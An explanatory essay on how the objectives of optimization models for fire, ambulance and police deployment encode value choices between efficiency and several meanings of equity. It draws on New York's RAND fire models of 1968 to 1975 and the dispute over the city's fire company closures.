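# Value choices in the models that allocate fire, ambulance and police services

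## How an allocation objective encodes a value choice

A city has a limited number of fire companies (a company is one fire vehicle with its crew), ambulances and police patrols, and must decide where they wait and which calls they answer. For a long time, cities decided this mostly by habit. *The Deployment of Emergency Services* (Walker, 1975), a guide for American city planners, described agencies that relied heavily on "traditions and rules of thumb". Mathematical models began to take over part of the work in the late 1960s. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) counts dozens of papers on the subject from the 1970s alone, many of which changed what New York and other cities did. *Methods for Allocating Urban Emergency Units* (Chaiken and Larson, 1972), an early survey, lists the decisions involved: how many units to have on duty, where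 to put them, what area each should cover, when to move them, and how police cars should patrol between calls.

Every allocation model maximizes or minimizes some quantity. Whoever chooses that quantity, often without a vote, also decides who waits longer, whom the service protects best and, for police, whose streets get patrols.

### The parts of a model

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) breaks an optimization into three parts. The decisions are the things the planner can change, such as which sites get a fire station. The objective function is the quantity to maximize or minimize. The constraints are conditions that every allocation must meet, most commonly a budget. The model also needs data, such as records of past calls and measured vehicle speeds.

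In an invented example, a road runs from a town centre to a suburb six minutes' drive away and on to a village fifteen minutes from the centre. The town can afford one ambulance. Of every 100 calls, 80 come from the centre, 15 from the suburb and 5 from the village. The response time, from the call for help to the arrival of the first unit, is the travel time plus the three minutes a crew needs to take the call and get moving. The ambulance could be kept at garage A in the centre, garage B four minutes from the centre along the road, or garage C seven minutes from the centre.

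The areas are numbered 1 to n, aᵢ is the number of calls from area i, and tᵢ is the response time to area i from the nearest garage in use. Only one garage can open, and the tᵢ depend on which one it is. Planners commonly use one of three objectives.

Minimize the average response time, with each area weighted by its calls:

(a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + aₙtₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Minimize the worst response time:

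max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Maximize coverage, the share of calls that a unit can reach within a set time T:

(sum of aᵢ over the areas where tᵢ ≤ T) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Specialists call the solution to the first a "median" and the solution to the second a "center" (Fang and Li, 2014, *Pluralistic Efficiency-Equity Tradeoffs in Locating Public Services*). With T at eight minutes, the three garages score as follows.

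| Garage | Centre (min) | Suburb (min) | Village (min) | Average per call (min) | Worst (min) | Calls reached within 8 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 18 | 4.65 | 18 | 80% |
| B | 7 | 5 | 14 | 7.05 | 14 | 95% |
| C | 10 | 4 | 11 | 9.15 | 11 | 15% |

Optimizing the average selects A, optimizing coverage selects B, and optimizing the worst case selects C, even though the calls and the road are the same and the arithmetic is correct each time. The village waits eleven or eighteen minutes depending on which objective the planner chose.

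Planners can also express a value as a constraint, which has a different effect. Suppose the council decides that nobody may wait more than 14 minutes. That rules out garage A. Of the remaining two, B has the lower average, and with B the village waits exactly 14 minutes. Laufer and colleagues point out that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints in this way, because once a constraint is met, it gives no reason to do better. In their example of city transport, a private operator might maximize profit subject to a required level of access for poor neighborhoods, while a public agency might maximize access subject to a budget. Both care about money and access, but the services they provide could be very different.

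### Where the value choices enter

The choice between average, worst case and coverage is at least easy to spot. Others sit in parts of the model that look like technical detail:

- A proxy measure stands in for what people want: fire analysts at the New York City-Rand Institute used response time in place of lives and property saved, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown", as they wrote in a 1975 passage that Thomson (2012) quotes.
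- Weights settle whose wait counts for how much: if the planner above counts the three areas equally, instead of counting calls, garage C has the lowest average and the ambulance leaves the town centre.
- The time threshold can decide everything in a coverage model, since a limit of five minutes selects garage A, eight minutes selects B and eleven selects C.
- Boundaries fix which areas the planner compares: by Thomson's account, the Rand analysts thought a company could close if response times nearby would stay as good as in other regions "of the same hazard", so the answer depended on which districts they had classed together.
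- A baseline is the state of affairs that the planner takes as given, and a department that makes its cuts wherever response times are shortest takes the present map as given, although earlier planners may have put those companies there because fires were frequent.
- Some things never enter the model at all: Behrman and Craig (1987), in *The Distribution of Public Services*, found that Baltimore's police patrols in 1972 followed officially reported crime, when about half of all crime never reached the police.

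### Efficiency and four meanings of equity

Efficiency here means the best total or average result for a given budget. Fire, police and ambulance services usually measure it by response time. Fang and Li note that analysts tend to associate the median with efficiency and the center with equity. Such measures are still in everyday use. In *Optimization-based strategic planning for geographical healthcare accessibility in developing countries*, Davila-Pena, Scaparra and den Hertog (2026) reviewed 56 studies that locate clinics, ambulances and other health services. Coverage, distance and cost dominate the objectives, and fewer than half of the studies include equity among their criteria. Only four report that anyone put the results into practice.

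Equity has several meanings that can conflict, and the worst case is a convenient measure of only one of them. E. S. Savas, who had been an analyst in New York's city government in the 1960s, made an early version of this point in *On Equity in Providing Public Services* (1978). He distinguished equity from efficiency and effectiveness as measures of performance, and complained that management scientists had generally neglected it. He gave four principles for distributing a service across a city: equal payments, equal outputs, equal inputs and equal satisfaction of demand. These principles are inconsistent because they reflect different values, so he concluded that "the choosing of values is, ultimately, a political process." *Notes on alternative conceptions of equity* (Vernez, 1978) listed five principles, including need and the "maximin" rule, which gives priority to whoever is worst off.

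Four meanings matter most for emergency services. Equal resources means the same number of companies or officers per resident, which Savas calls equal inputs. Equal service means the same response time or the same results everywhere, which he calls equal outputs. Service by need means sending more to places with more danger. Priority to the worst served means shortening the longest wait before any other. Need is close to Savas's "demand", but Lucy and Mladenka, in *The Paradox of Urban Service Distribution*, a text for city administrators, rightly distinguish the two. Demand is what people ask for through calls, complaints and use. Need is a condition that an outsider can judge, such as flammable houses standing close together, and people who have it may never ask for help.

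How far apart the meanings can lie is easy to work out. Take a city with ten fire companies and two districts of equal population. The dense district covers 4 square miles and has four fires for every one in the sprawling district, which covers 16. Walker gives a rule that the average distance to a fire rises with the square root of the area per available company. On that rule the principles divide the ten companies like this:

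| Principle | Companies in dense district | Companies in sprawling district | Average distance in sprawling district, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources per resident | 5 | 5 | 2 times |
| Equal service (same average distance) | 2 | 8 | the same |
| Service by need (in proportion to fires) | 8 | 2 | 4 times |
| Efficiency (shortest average distance per fire) | 6 | 4 | about 2.4 times |

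Giving priority to the worst served produces the same split as equal service here, but the two can differ. If a mountain road keeps one hamlet's response time at twenty minutes whatever the city spends, the city could make service equal by slowing responses everywhere else to twenty minutes. Priority to the worst served gives no reason to do this, because it would not help the hamlet.

Even one of these meanings can involve a further choice. For the police, Lucy and Mladenka distinguish equal numbers of officers per 1,000 residents, equal response times, and equal clearance rates (the share of crimes for which the police arrest a suspect). Equal clearance rates are far harder to achieve than equal staffing, because a city can set the number of officers directly, but clearance rates depend on much that a police chief does not control.

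The conflict is not always total. Lucy and Mladenka suggest guaranteeing every neighborhood a minimum standard and distributing whatever is left by need. They report in *Decision Rules and the Distribution of Urban Public Services* that Rochester, New York, did roughly this, giving each police district a minimum number of patrol officers and assigning the rest according to calls and crime rates. People can still disagree about how high the minimum should be. *The costs of service equalization*, a study of police and fire protection in Boston, estimated the cost of different standards of equality and concluded that a city could distribute existing services more equitably without a massive increase in spending.

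### Hidden, undebated, wrong and contested

People who object to an allocation model often say that its values are hidden, and sometimes they are. *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (Coyle, Brookings, 2020) describes the algorithm that produced British school grades when the pandemic stopped exams. Officials wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. Outsiders learned only when the algorithm was published that it gave most weight to matching each school's past results, which penalized the best pupils at schools that usually did badly.

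More often the choice is written down but nobody has debated it. Walker listed the assumptions and data behind each of Rand's models in a report that any planner could order. This disclosure is useful, but a council that never reads the report has not debated the choice. Lucy and Mladenka explain why debate tends not to follow. A technical rule looks fair because officials apply it evenly, and few people outside the department understand how it affects particular neighborhoods, so hardly anyone challenges it. Publishing a model makes its assumptions available but does little to prompt debate unless someone also explains the consequences to the people affected.

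A wrong objective is also different from a contested one. An objective is wrong if it fails by the standards of the people who chose it, which more data can reveal. Police departments once divided patrols by "hazard" formulas, which were weighted averages of factors such as crime rates, arrests and precinct size. Green and Kolesar recount that the analyst Richard Larson showed these formulas did not work the way commanders thought, which left commanders no reason to defend them. An objective is contested if people understand it and still disagree about it. A resident of the village and a resident of the town centre might accept every number in the table and still disagree over garages A and C, and more data will not settle that disagreement.

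Real disputes mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Thomson mapped New York's fire company closures of 2003 and the further closures proposed in 2011 against response times and the number of incidents, both taken from the same records. On the map of response times, the cuts look mild because they mostly fall where help arrives fastest. On the maps of fires, casualties and medical calls, 21 of the 26 cuts lie in or right beside the areas with the most incidents. If the city aimed to save lives, the choice of which map to rely on is partly a factual question. If it aimed to keep response times even across the city, Thomson and the fire department simply wanted different things.

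Intent is even harder to establish. A planner may leave something out carelessly or deliberately, and Laufer and colleagues observe that no one can tell which from the equations alone.

### Whether a model makes the choice easier to see

The customary rules that preceded computer models also encoded value choices, and were arguably harder to inspect. Police officials in Boston, Charlotte, Houston, Richmond and Rochester told Lucy and Mladenka that they tried to give every district an equal response time, but four of the five departments neither collected nor analyzed the figures that would have shown whether they did.

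Behrman and Craig inferred Baltimore's unwritten objective for allocating police from the patrols, crime and population of 79 police beats in 1972. They assumed that the city had placed its patrols as if it were maximizing some function of safety in each neighborhood. They estimated that the city gave up some total safety to spread safety more evenly. It also appeared to give more weight to poorer neighborhoods and to those with fewer elderly residents, while race had no significant effect. These results depend on the form of the equations, and Behrman and Craig concede that it is hard to distinguish a neighborhood that the city favored from one that merely needed more policing. Their estimate appeared fifteen years after the patrols it describes. If the police had used a model with explicit weights, a council member could have asked for the weights at the time. New York's fire analysts built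 a similar model in the 1970s, in which a single trade-off parameter set the balance between a low citywide average response time and even response times across regions.

The best argument for models is that having to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that had been implicit and obscured, as Coyle and Weller (2020) argue in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*. Coyle's Brookings essay adds a drawback that enthusiasts tend to leave out, which is that explicit objectives can make agreement harder. Politicians often reach agreement by leaving their aims vague, and people who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or reform can still agree on sentencing guidelines. In the same way, a council can vote for a new ambulance garage without deciding whether it is meant to improve the town's average or to serve the village. Once the council has to specify an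 objective function, one side will see that it has lost.

The gain in visibility also depends on how officials present the result. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating the word "optimal" as a justification in itself. Garages A, B and C are each optimal under a different objective, so a mayor who announces the optimal site without naming the objective has not explained why the village waits.

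## New York's fire deployment models, 1968 to 1975

The New York Fire Department received 116,000 alarms in 1963 and 227,000 in 1968. By Green and Kolesar's account its firefighting resources barely grew over those five years, although its operating costs were rising by more than 20 percent a year, mostly because of wages. Some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour around the clock. The city had tried the usual remedy of hiring. Wolfe, in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal of a book about the period, counts nearly 1,400 new firefighters between 1964 and 1970, and ten new companies in 1967 and 1968 alone. On a force of about 14,000 that was a modest addition, and alarms kept climbing. (Neither account is detached. Kolesar helped to build the models, and Wolfe belongs to the family of John O'Hagan, the fire chief whose department used them.)

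Frederick Hayes, budget director to Mayor John Lindsay, wanted a research institute devoted to the city's problems. When a plan to get Ford Foundation money failed, he went to the RAND Corporation, a California think tank that had grown out of research for the US Air Force and was looking for civilian work. The RAND Fire Project ran from January 1968 until September 1975, when the New York City-Rand Institute closed.

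The analysts first worked on communications, because dispatchers still relied on a telegraph bell system from the days of horse-drawn engines. They soon concluded that a new computer alone would not solve much, and won the department's support to study how many companies it needed and where to put them. They slept in firehouses, sat beside dispatchers and spent months cleaning up punch cards that held five years of alarm records nobody had analyzed. Their first large product was a simulation of the whole department that let them test policies without putting homes at risk, but the models that most influenced decisions were much simpler.

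### The square-root law

After days in a room covered with maps of firehouses and fires, Kolesar asked why there was no general law for how many companies a place needed. Edward Blum, who led the project, immediately answered that response distance falls with the square root of the number of companies, because "Distance is the square root of area." The team then spent months developing and testing the idea.

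The intuition is that companies divide a region into patches. With four times as many companies, each patch has a quarter of the area and is therefore half as wide, so engines travel half as far. Walker's 1975 guide gives the law in this form:

D = k√(A / (M − b))

D is the average distance, in miles, from an incident to the closest available company. A is the area of the region in square miles, M is the number of companies stationed there, and b is the average number busy at any moment. To find b, the planner multiplies the number of alarms per hour by the average company-hours each alarm uses. The constant k depends on the street pattern and on how the units are spread out. RAND found that k varied little from place to place. It was about 0.55 for vehicles that wait at fixed stations and about 0.83 for police cars already on the move. In Walker's example, a region of four square miles has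 ten units, one of them busy, and k is 0.5. The average distance is then 0.5√(4/9), or a third of a mile.

The law can also run backwards, from a target distance to the number of companies:

M = b + A(k/D)²

The city would need 37 companies instead of ten to halve the average distance in Walker's region, from a third of a mile to a sixth. The benefit of adding companies diminishes very quickly. For the same reason, the more companies a district already has, the less its average distance rises when one closes. The least harmful closure by this measure will therefore tend to be in a district with many companies.

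Kolesar and Blum derived the square-root law for an idealized, infinitely large region with incidents spread evenly and stations either on a regular grid or at random. Walker reports that it held "remarkably well" in much less regular conditions, both in field data and in the simulation. But the law gives only an average for a whole region, which hides differences within it, and it does not account for rivers, railway lines or the actual addresses of firehouses. Walker (1974), in *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems*, describes a region of Yonkers, just north of New York City, where all six fire companies were in the southern half. A fire in the north could wait five and a half minutes for the first unit, while the longest wait in another company's district was under three minutes.

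### From miles to minutes

The department judged itself by response time, and nobody in it knew how fast fire engines travelled. In the summer of 1971 fifteen companies took stopwatches on more than 2,000 runs. The firefighters' union resisted at first, and some of the stopwatches ended up thrown against firehouse walls. With the data that survived, Kolesar, Walker and Jack Hausner tested a simple physical account of a fire engine's trip, which they published as *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975). Walker's guide gives typical values from several cities, with T as the travel time in minutes:

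T = 2.10√D, for trips of up to 0.38 miles

T = 0.65 + 1.70D, for longer trips

On a short trip the engine never reaches cruising speed, and travel time grows with the square root of distance, as it would if the driver accelerated steadily for half of the way and braked at the same rate for the other half. After 0.38 miles, every additional mile takes 1.7 minutes, a cruising speed of about 35 miles an hour. A half-mile trip takes a minute and a half, and a two-mile trip just over four minutes. Traffic and time of day made surprisingly little difference in New York. Wolfe writes that satellite positioning data recently confirmed the response-time study.

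The team focused on travel time because moving a firehouse generally does not change how long a dispatcher takes to handle a call or how long a crew takes to get ready.

### Rider's trade-off parameter

The square-root law predicts the result of an allocation but does not show which allocation is better. Kenneth Rider, who joined the project from Columbia University, addressed this problem in the Parametric Allocation Model, which RAND developed in 1972 and 1973.

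The planner first divides the city into regions and enters the area, alarm rates and fire hazards of each, then enters the total number of companies and a trade-off parameter, P. The program gives every region enough companies to handle its average workload and distributes the rest according to P. It prints the expected travel times and workloads, and a planner who dislikes them can try again, at about twenty cents a run.

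According to Walker's guide, the program equalizes average travel times across regions when P is 0 and minimizes the average travel time to all incidents in the city when P is 1. Values between 0 and 1 give compromises between these two goals. A large P equalizes the workload of the companies.

A single formula covers all of these. Thomas (1977), in *Application of Fire Protection Models in Urban Planning*, a master's report that draws on Rider's technical paper, gives the objective as a weighted sum of regional travel times, each raised to a power that depends on P. A power of 1/P produces the results that Walker lists:

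minimize w₁T₁^(1/P) + w₂T₂^(1/P) + … + wᵣTᵣ^(1/P)

subject to M₁ + M₂ + … + Mᵣ = the total number of companies

There are r regions. For region i, Tᵢ is the average travel time when it has Mᵢ companies, and wᵢ is its weight, such as its number of alarms. When P is 1, the power is also 1 and the sum is an ordinary weighted total. As P approaches 0, the power grows without limit, so the slowest region dominates the sum, which can be reduced only by moving companies there until that region is no longer the slowest. As P becomes very large, the power shrinks towards 0, and the best allocation puts companies in proportion to alarms.

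The effect on the allocation is easier to see after some algebra. If travel time is proportional to distance, no companies are busy and k is the same everywhere, the square-root law turns the objective into a sharing rule:

Mᵢ is proportional to wᵢ^(2P/(2P+1)) × Aᵢ^(1/(2P+1))

At P = 0, the allocation depends only on area. At P = 1, alarms have an exponent of two thirds and area an exponent of one third. Even this "efficient" setting therefore gives a district with eight times the alarms of another district of the same area only four times as many companies. Raising P moves companies from districts with more land to districts with more alarms.

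### Two districts and ten companies

This example uses the same city with ten companies, but with a wider gap in calls. The dense district (A) covers 4 square miles and has 900 calls a year, while the sprawling district (B) covers 16 square miles and has 100. No companies are busy, and k is 0.5.

| Setting of P | Companies in A and B | Average distance in A (miles) | Average distance in B (miles) | Average over all calls (miles) | Calls per company in A and B |
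|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal distance) | 2 and 8 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 450 and 13 |
| ½ (a compromise) | 6 and 4 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 150 and 25 |
| 1 (lowest average) | 7 and 3 | 0.38 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 129 and 33 |
| Very large (equal workload) | 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 100 and 100 |

In this city, strict equality leaves each of the eight companies in B with about one call a month, while the two in A each have more than one a day. It also makes 900 callers wait longer to shorten the wait for 100. Equal workload puts B's callers an average of two miles from help, though it may look fair to firefighters.

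The middle rows are harder to choose between. Going from the lowest average to the compromise moves one company from A to B. This lengthens the average trip citywide by about 60 feet, shortens it in B by about 800 feet and lengthens it in A by 160. A planner who insists on the lowest average gains only 60 feet, which is surely less than the error in any of these estimates. Because the average is almost flat near its minimum, a city can often make trips in different areas much more equal there with very little increase in the average.

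The same flatness makes cuts contentious. Suppose the city starts with 7 companies in A and 3 in B and must close one. Closing one in A adds about 27 miles of travel over the year's calls, and closing one in B adds about 26. Because the totals are so close, the choice is mainly about who bears the loss. On Walker's travel-time curve, the closure in A would delay each of 900 calls by roughly three seconds, while the closure in B would delay each of 100 calls by about 26 seconds. A planner who wants equal distances would close a company in A, where help is already nearest. One who wants equal workloads would close one in B, where the crews are least busy.

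Citywide averages can hide such a loss. Swersey, who had worked on the RAND Fire Project, studied the closure of one engine company in New Haven, Connecticut, with Goldring and Geyer (*Improving Fire Department Productivity*, 1993). The closure would have raised the city's average travel time for the first engine by less than five seconds. They call that number misleading because the increase in the area around the firehouse would have been about 45 seconds.

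Walker's 1974 RAND paper gives an example in which ten companies serve two regions of about equal size, one with many fires and one with few. Minimizing total response time puts eight companies in the busy region and two in the quiet one, while equalizing response times requires five in each. Walker presents this as a choice without a single correct answer but leans toward the quiet region, arguing that its residents probably pay more taxes and should not be "so severely penalized for being careful and not having a lot of fires."

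The argument about taxes at least rests on a recognizable principle, close to what Savas later called equal payments. The argument about care is much weaker, because it assumes that residents have earned a low fire rate. Fire rates also depend heavily on the buildings, and a tenant in a less fire-resistant building may be as careful as anyone. In the New York records that Thomson analyzed for 2007 to 2010, 79 percent of serious fires broke out in wood-frame or other buildings that were not fire-resistive.

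Walker observed that fire departments generally ended up between the extremes, and Rider could express their position as a value of P. *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1976), Rider's main journal article on the method, reports that one value of P closely reproduced New York's existing allocation. Walker's guide adds that a value between 0 and 1 came close to the actual allocations in several cities. The fitted value is a useful description, like Behrman and Craig's estimate for Baltimore's police, but it does not show that anyone in New York ever weighed equal service against the lowest average and chose it. Old property lines, insurance rules and aldermen's favours could have produced an allocation that the same P happens to fit.

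### What a minute is worth

All of these settings distribute travel time (or, with a large P, work) without reference to deaths or burned buildings. The analysts knew this from the start. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) discussed internal measures of performance as proxies for the results that matter, and treated loss of life as a separate difficulty because it is rare. By Wolfe's figures, 310 civilians died in 245 fires in 1970, when the city was having about 38,000 structural fires a year. With so few fatal fires, no analyst could expect to detect the effect of relocating one company. The team presumed that faster responses would reduce deaths and damage.

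RAND eventually measured part of the effect in *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), which used 115,000 structural fires in New York between 1968 and 1970. The study defined a fire as serious if it destroyed more than 15 percent of the building's contents, and estimated that between 3 and 7 percent of fires were already serious when the dispatcher sent the first company. The share that were serious when firefighters arrived increased with distance in nine of the ten cases examined. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings, it typically rose by about 5 percent for each extra mile.

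Nine cases out of ten is decent support for the presumption that distance matters, but the size of the effect depends on whether "5 percent" is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. The summary also gives the share of fires already serious at dispatch as "10 percent smaller" for telephone alarms than for street alarm boxes. That comparison has to be relative, because the share was never above 7 percent. If the figure for distance is relative too, an extra mile turns 5 serious fires in 100 into 5.25, or one more serious fire in every 400 fires. If it means percentage points, the effect is twenty times as large. The relative reading seems more likely, and it implies that the first company's distance made a rather small difference to the state of the fire it found.

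The study measured damage at the moment crews arrived. A small difference in that damage does not necessarily mean a small difference to the people inside, because a fire keeps growing while crews connect hoses, and a person trapped by smoke can die in a fire that destroys little property.

If each extra mile did the same harm at every distance, that would also matter for P. The allocation that minimizes serious fires would be the one with the lowest total distance, provided that the planner gives more weight to districts whose buildings burn badly. Equal travel times would then cause some additional damage, and people who want them would have to defend them as fair rather than safer.

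RAND published the study in 1977, after the models had guided several rounds of cuts. Swersey and colleagues wrote in 1993 that attempts to establish what a minute of response time is worth had still produced no generally valid results, so studies of fire station locations continued to use travel time. They also mentioned the one attempt to work out how much the first engine's arrival matters compared with the second's. Its author gave the first engine twice the weight, based on interviews with a single New York fire officer.

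Rider's descriptions of the method show how easily the proxy, travel time, can replace the goal of reducing fire risk. In *Introduction to a method for the allocation of fire companies*, Rider (1975) presents it as a compromise between equal coverage and the lowest "total citywide fire risk". In the 1976 article, the compromise is between equal coverage and the lowest citywide travel time. Minimizing travel time is equivalent to minimizing risk only if a minute of travel time matters equally in every district.

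### Which fires count, and which districts

A planner who wants to minimize the average travel time to incidents has to decide whether false alarms count as incidents. There are reasons on both sides, since a false alarm harms nobody but still occupies a crew. The decision looks like data cleaning, but it can change where companies are placed. If 500 of A's 900 calls in the example above are false alarms, minimizing the average gives A seven companies when they are counted and six when they are not.

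For some purposes the analysts looked only at serious fires. According to Swersey and colleagues, the RAND Fire Project in New York defined a serious fire as any incident in a non-vacant building that required two ladder companies to work. Leaving out vacant buildings makes sense if the aim is to save residents, but it affects some neighborhoods more than others. In the department's figures for 1975, which Wolfe reproduces, 21 percent of structural fires across the city and 30 percent in the Bronx were in buildings that were vacant, or partly vacant and deteriorating. Fires in vacant buildings can spread to occupied ones next door, and a borough with many such fires would look somewhat less needy under this definition than its residents might have thought.

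The model also depended on hazard regions, areas that planners class as having similar fire risks. Under Walker's guide, each region should be compact, contain at least two companies of the same type, and be fairly uniform in its dangers and alarm rates. Grouping areas this way is sensible, because a block of old tenements and scattered houses with large gardens should not be held to the same travel time. But a tenement district with an average travel time of 1.3 minutes appears to have a company to spare if the other districts in its class average 1.5, and appears short of one if they average 1.1, even though its own fires and buildings are the same in both cases.

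In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. Edward Ignall, Kolesar, Swersey and four colleagues reported in *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975) that these changes had produced a "more equitable distribution" of companies. Thomson reads the article to mean that the team sought a better balance of response times between areas with similar hazard ratings, which is equal service within a hazard class. Someone who thinks that companies should go where the fires are, which is service by need, could call the same changes less equitable.

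### Busy companies and adaptive response

Walker wrote in 1974 that Brooklyn sometimes had 20 or 25 fire alarms in progress at once on a summer evening. In Yonkers, two alarms overlapped less than 2 percent of the time. Models that work well in a quiet city can work poorly in a busy one, because the crews at the nearest firehouse may already be out.

The square-root law accounts for this through b, the average number of busy companies. Using an average saves a great deal of computation, and Walker recommends it wherever more than two companies are free on average. But it underestimates travel distance when the number of free companies varies, because losing a company lengthens trips more than gaining one shortens them. In a region where all four companies are free half of the time and only one is free the other half, the average number free is 2.5, but the true average distance is 19 percent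 longer than the formula gives. If three quarters of the calls come during the busy half, it is 38 percent longer. This is an extreme case, and the law held up in RAND's tests across a wide range of alarm rates. Still, any error of this kind makes the busiest districts look better protected than they are.

Another RAND model, the Firehouse Site Evaluation Model, estimates travel times from actual firehouse addresses and assumes that every company is always available. Walker considered this reasonable if an average company was available at least 90 percent of the time. A company that answered 8,000 alarms a year could meet that standard only if each one took less than about six and a half minutes. New York's busiest companies were outside the model's intended range, yet Green and Kolesar write that the model later played a central part in decisions about closures.

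The project's main remedy for the pressure itself was adaptive response. Traditionally the department sent the same number of companies to every alarm. From November 1972, in areas with many fires, it sent fewer at first to alarms likely to be minor. The mathematics was elaborate, but the dispatchers received a ranked list of high-priority alarm boxes in the most stressed neighborhoods.

The square-root law shows why smaller first dispatches could help. If ten companies cover four square miles and each of six alarms an hour uses up one company-hour, six companies are busy on average and four are free. With k at 0.55, the next fire is then 0.55 miles from the nearest free company. If smaller first dispatches reduce the work to 0.7 company-hours per alarm, almost six companies are free and the distance falls to 0.46 miles. Everyone whose fire comes next benefits, but someone whose serious fire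 looked minor when the call came in has to wait for companies that the old policy would have sent at once. *An Algorithm for the Initial Dispatch of Fire Companies* (1982), which Ignall, Grace Carter and Rider wrote for the department's computer system, argues that the old policy ignored the firefighters' workload and assumed that all the companies on the list were free, which at high alarm rates they often were not.

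Where companies are seldom busy, the policy weakens the first response to some fires and has almost no benefit. Yonkers had adopted a similar policy, sending one engine company and one ladder company to alarms from street boxes between noon and midnight. The city had fewer than five false alarms a day, and its busiest company went out about three times a day. RAND advised the city to send two of each. The busiest company would make less than one extra run a day, and about 100 building fires a year would get a stronger first response. Walker acknowledged in a 1974 paper that New York's best-known innovations were of little or no use in most other cities.

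The department kept the same number of companies on duty at all hours, although both real fires and false alarms peaked in the evening. The analysts devised several schedules that would have matched companies to fires more directly, with more crews on duty in the evening and fewer at other times. The firefighters' union defeated every schedule, so the models had to treat constant staffing as a constraint.

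### Who chose the value of P

The modelers defend their work by saying that they left the choice to officials. Rider writes that the method makes it unnecessary to pick an objective in advance, because the decision-maker can vary P and look at the results. Thomas similarly describes the model's philosophy as leaving the choice between allocations to managers, who should consider all the objectives and consequences. Wolfe goes further, insisting that RAND supplied tools for measurement and "was not in the room when the decisions were made."

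Yonkers shows how this was supposed to work. RAND calculated that moving one engine company slightly north would cut the longest wait in its region from five and a half minutes to four and a half, but would make some other companies busier. The fire department and the budget director judged the move worthwhile, and the city bought the site. Adding a ladder company at the new firehouse would have cut the longest wait for a ladder from 6.1 minutes to 4.3, but would have cost more than $450,000 a year. Walker asked whether the improvement was worth the money but did not answer. Walker also wrote that whether the existing distribution of companies was fair depended strongly on "local values and priorities".

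The defence is a good one for P. Few public models of any period have required the user to set the main value judgment. But P covers only one range of choices, from equal travel times through the lowest average to equal workloads. An official who wanted the fewest deaths, or extra protection for districts of wooden houses, could not get it by changing P and would have needed someone to change the weights. The analysts had also decided what counted as a serious fire before any official used the model.

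The model also did not determine how many companies the city should have, which mattered most when money ran out. In December 1974 and June 1975 the city ordered the department to make substantial cuts, and the department used the model to decide which regions should lose companies. The size of the cuts was already fixed, so P could affect only how they were distributed among regions.

The choice was left to officials, not the public. Only fire chiefs, budget staff and a few analysts saw the printouts. Each run cost twenty cents, so the department could have spent two dollars to show the City Council how ten different values of P would affect every district in New York.

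## New York's fire company closures and the dispute over their effects

Between 1972 and 1975 New York's fire department closed companies in some of the neighborhoods where fires were most frequent. During the 1970s parts of the South Bronx and northern Brooklyn lost much of their older housing to fire and abandonment. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who have studied the closures since 1975, argue that the closures caused the destruction and that RAND's models were to blame. Joe Flood makes a similar case in *The Fires* (2010), which Wolfe set out to rebut. The modelers rejected the charge. The historian Bench Ansfield blames landlords who burned their own buildings for the insurance.

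### What closed, and when

The city closed fire companies in four rounds, one of which it reversed almost immediately. The table relies mainly on Wolfe, and on Thomson (2012) for the method used in 1972.

| When | What the department did | How it chose |
|---|---|---|
| November 1972 | Disbanded 6 companies and moved 7 | Used the square-root law to compare response times between areas with similar hazards |
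| December 1974 | Disbanded 8 companies | Used Rider's allocation model to choose regions, then looked for companies with others close by |
| July 1975 | Closed 21 companies and reopened them all within 17 days | Used Rider's model to choose regions |
| November 1975 | Closed 7 companies | Chose places where it expected the least effect, by Wolfe's account |

The city ordered the third round in June 1975, and it took effect on July 2, when 1,600 firefighters also lost their jobs. State money arrived two days later, and 14 of the companies reopened. For the 1974 round, Mayor Abraham Beame had announced twelve closures, but O'Hagan, by then fire commissioner, bargained the number down to eight by giving up two small fireboats and several support units.

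Many of the companies that closed or moved were second sections, extra companies that the department had stationed in the firehouses of its busiest companies from 1967 on. Wolfe counts twelve of them, ten of which the department disbanded or moved in 1972 and 1974. According to court papers from 1974, staff chose companies by looking for ones with others nearby, then calculating response times for the companies that would remain. A second section shared its address with another company, so it was bound to look expendable on this test. To soften the loss, the department assigned five squads, which could do the work of an engine or a ladder company, to areas that had lost companies. It also kept crews of six instead of five on 32 companies in poor neighborhoods.

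### How many companies the city lost

The Wallaces count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. Wolfe counts 28 disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977, a net loss of only five. (Wolfe's figures for the separate boroughs add up to 21 openings, which would make the net loss seven.)

Much of the gap comes from the starting year. Wolfe's period includes the late 1960s, when the department was adding companies, while the Wallaces start near the peak. The rest depends on what counts as a loss. The three rounds of lasting closures eliminated 21 companies, or 28 if companies that moved away count as losses to the neighborhoods they left. Critics do count them, and The Riverdale Press' *Plague on our houses returns* lists "permanent relocations from poor minority neighborhoods" alongside closings. The other seven of the 35 may be squads or other special units, which Wolfe counts separately,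 but Thomson repeats the figure of 35 without listing the companies. Gotham Gazette's *Firehouses* gives a third figure, 32 closures under Beame alone. That is more than twice the 15 lasting closures of 1974 and 1975, so it probably includes companies that closed for a few days.

The dispute extends to individual companies. Flood treats the second section of the Bronx's Ladder 27 as a closure. Wolfe replies that the department disbanded it to create Ladder 58 at the same address, so its neighbors lost nothing.

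The starting year matters most in the Bronx, which gained ten companies and lost five over Wolfe's period. The borough had more companies in 1977 than in 1965 but slightly fewer than in 1971, and one of the remaining companies had moved to Throgs Neck, a quieter area on the borough's edge.

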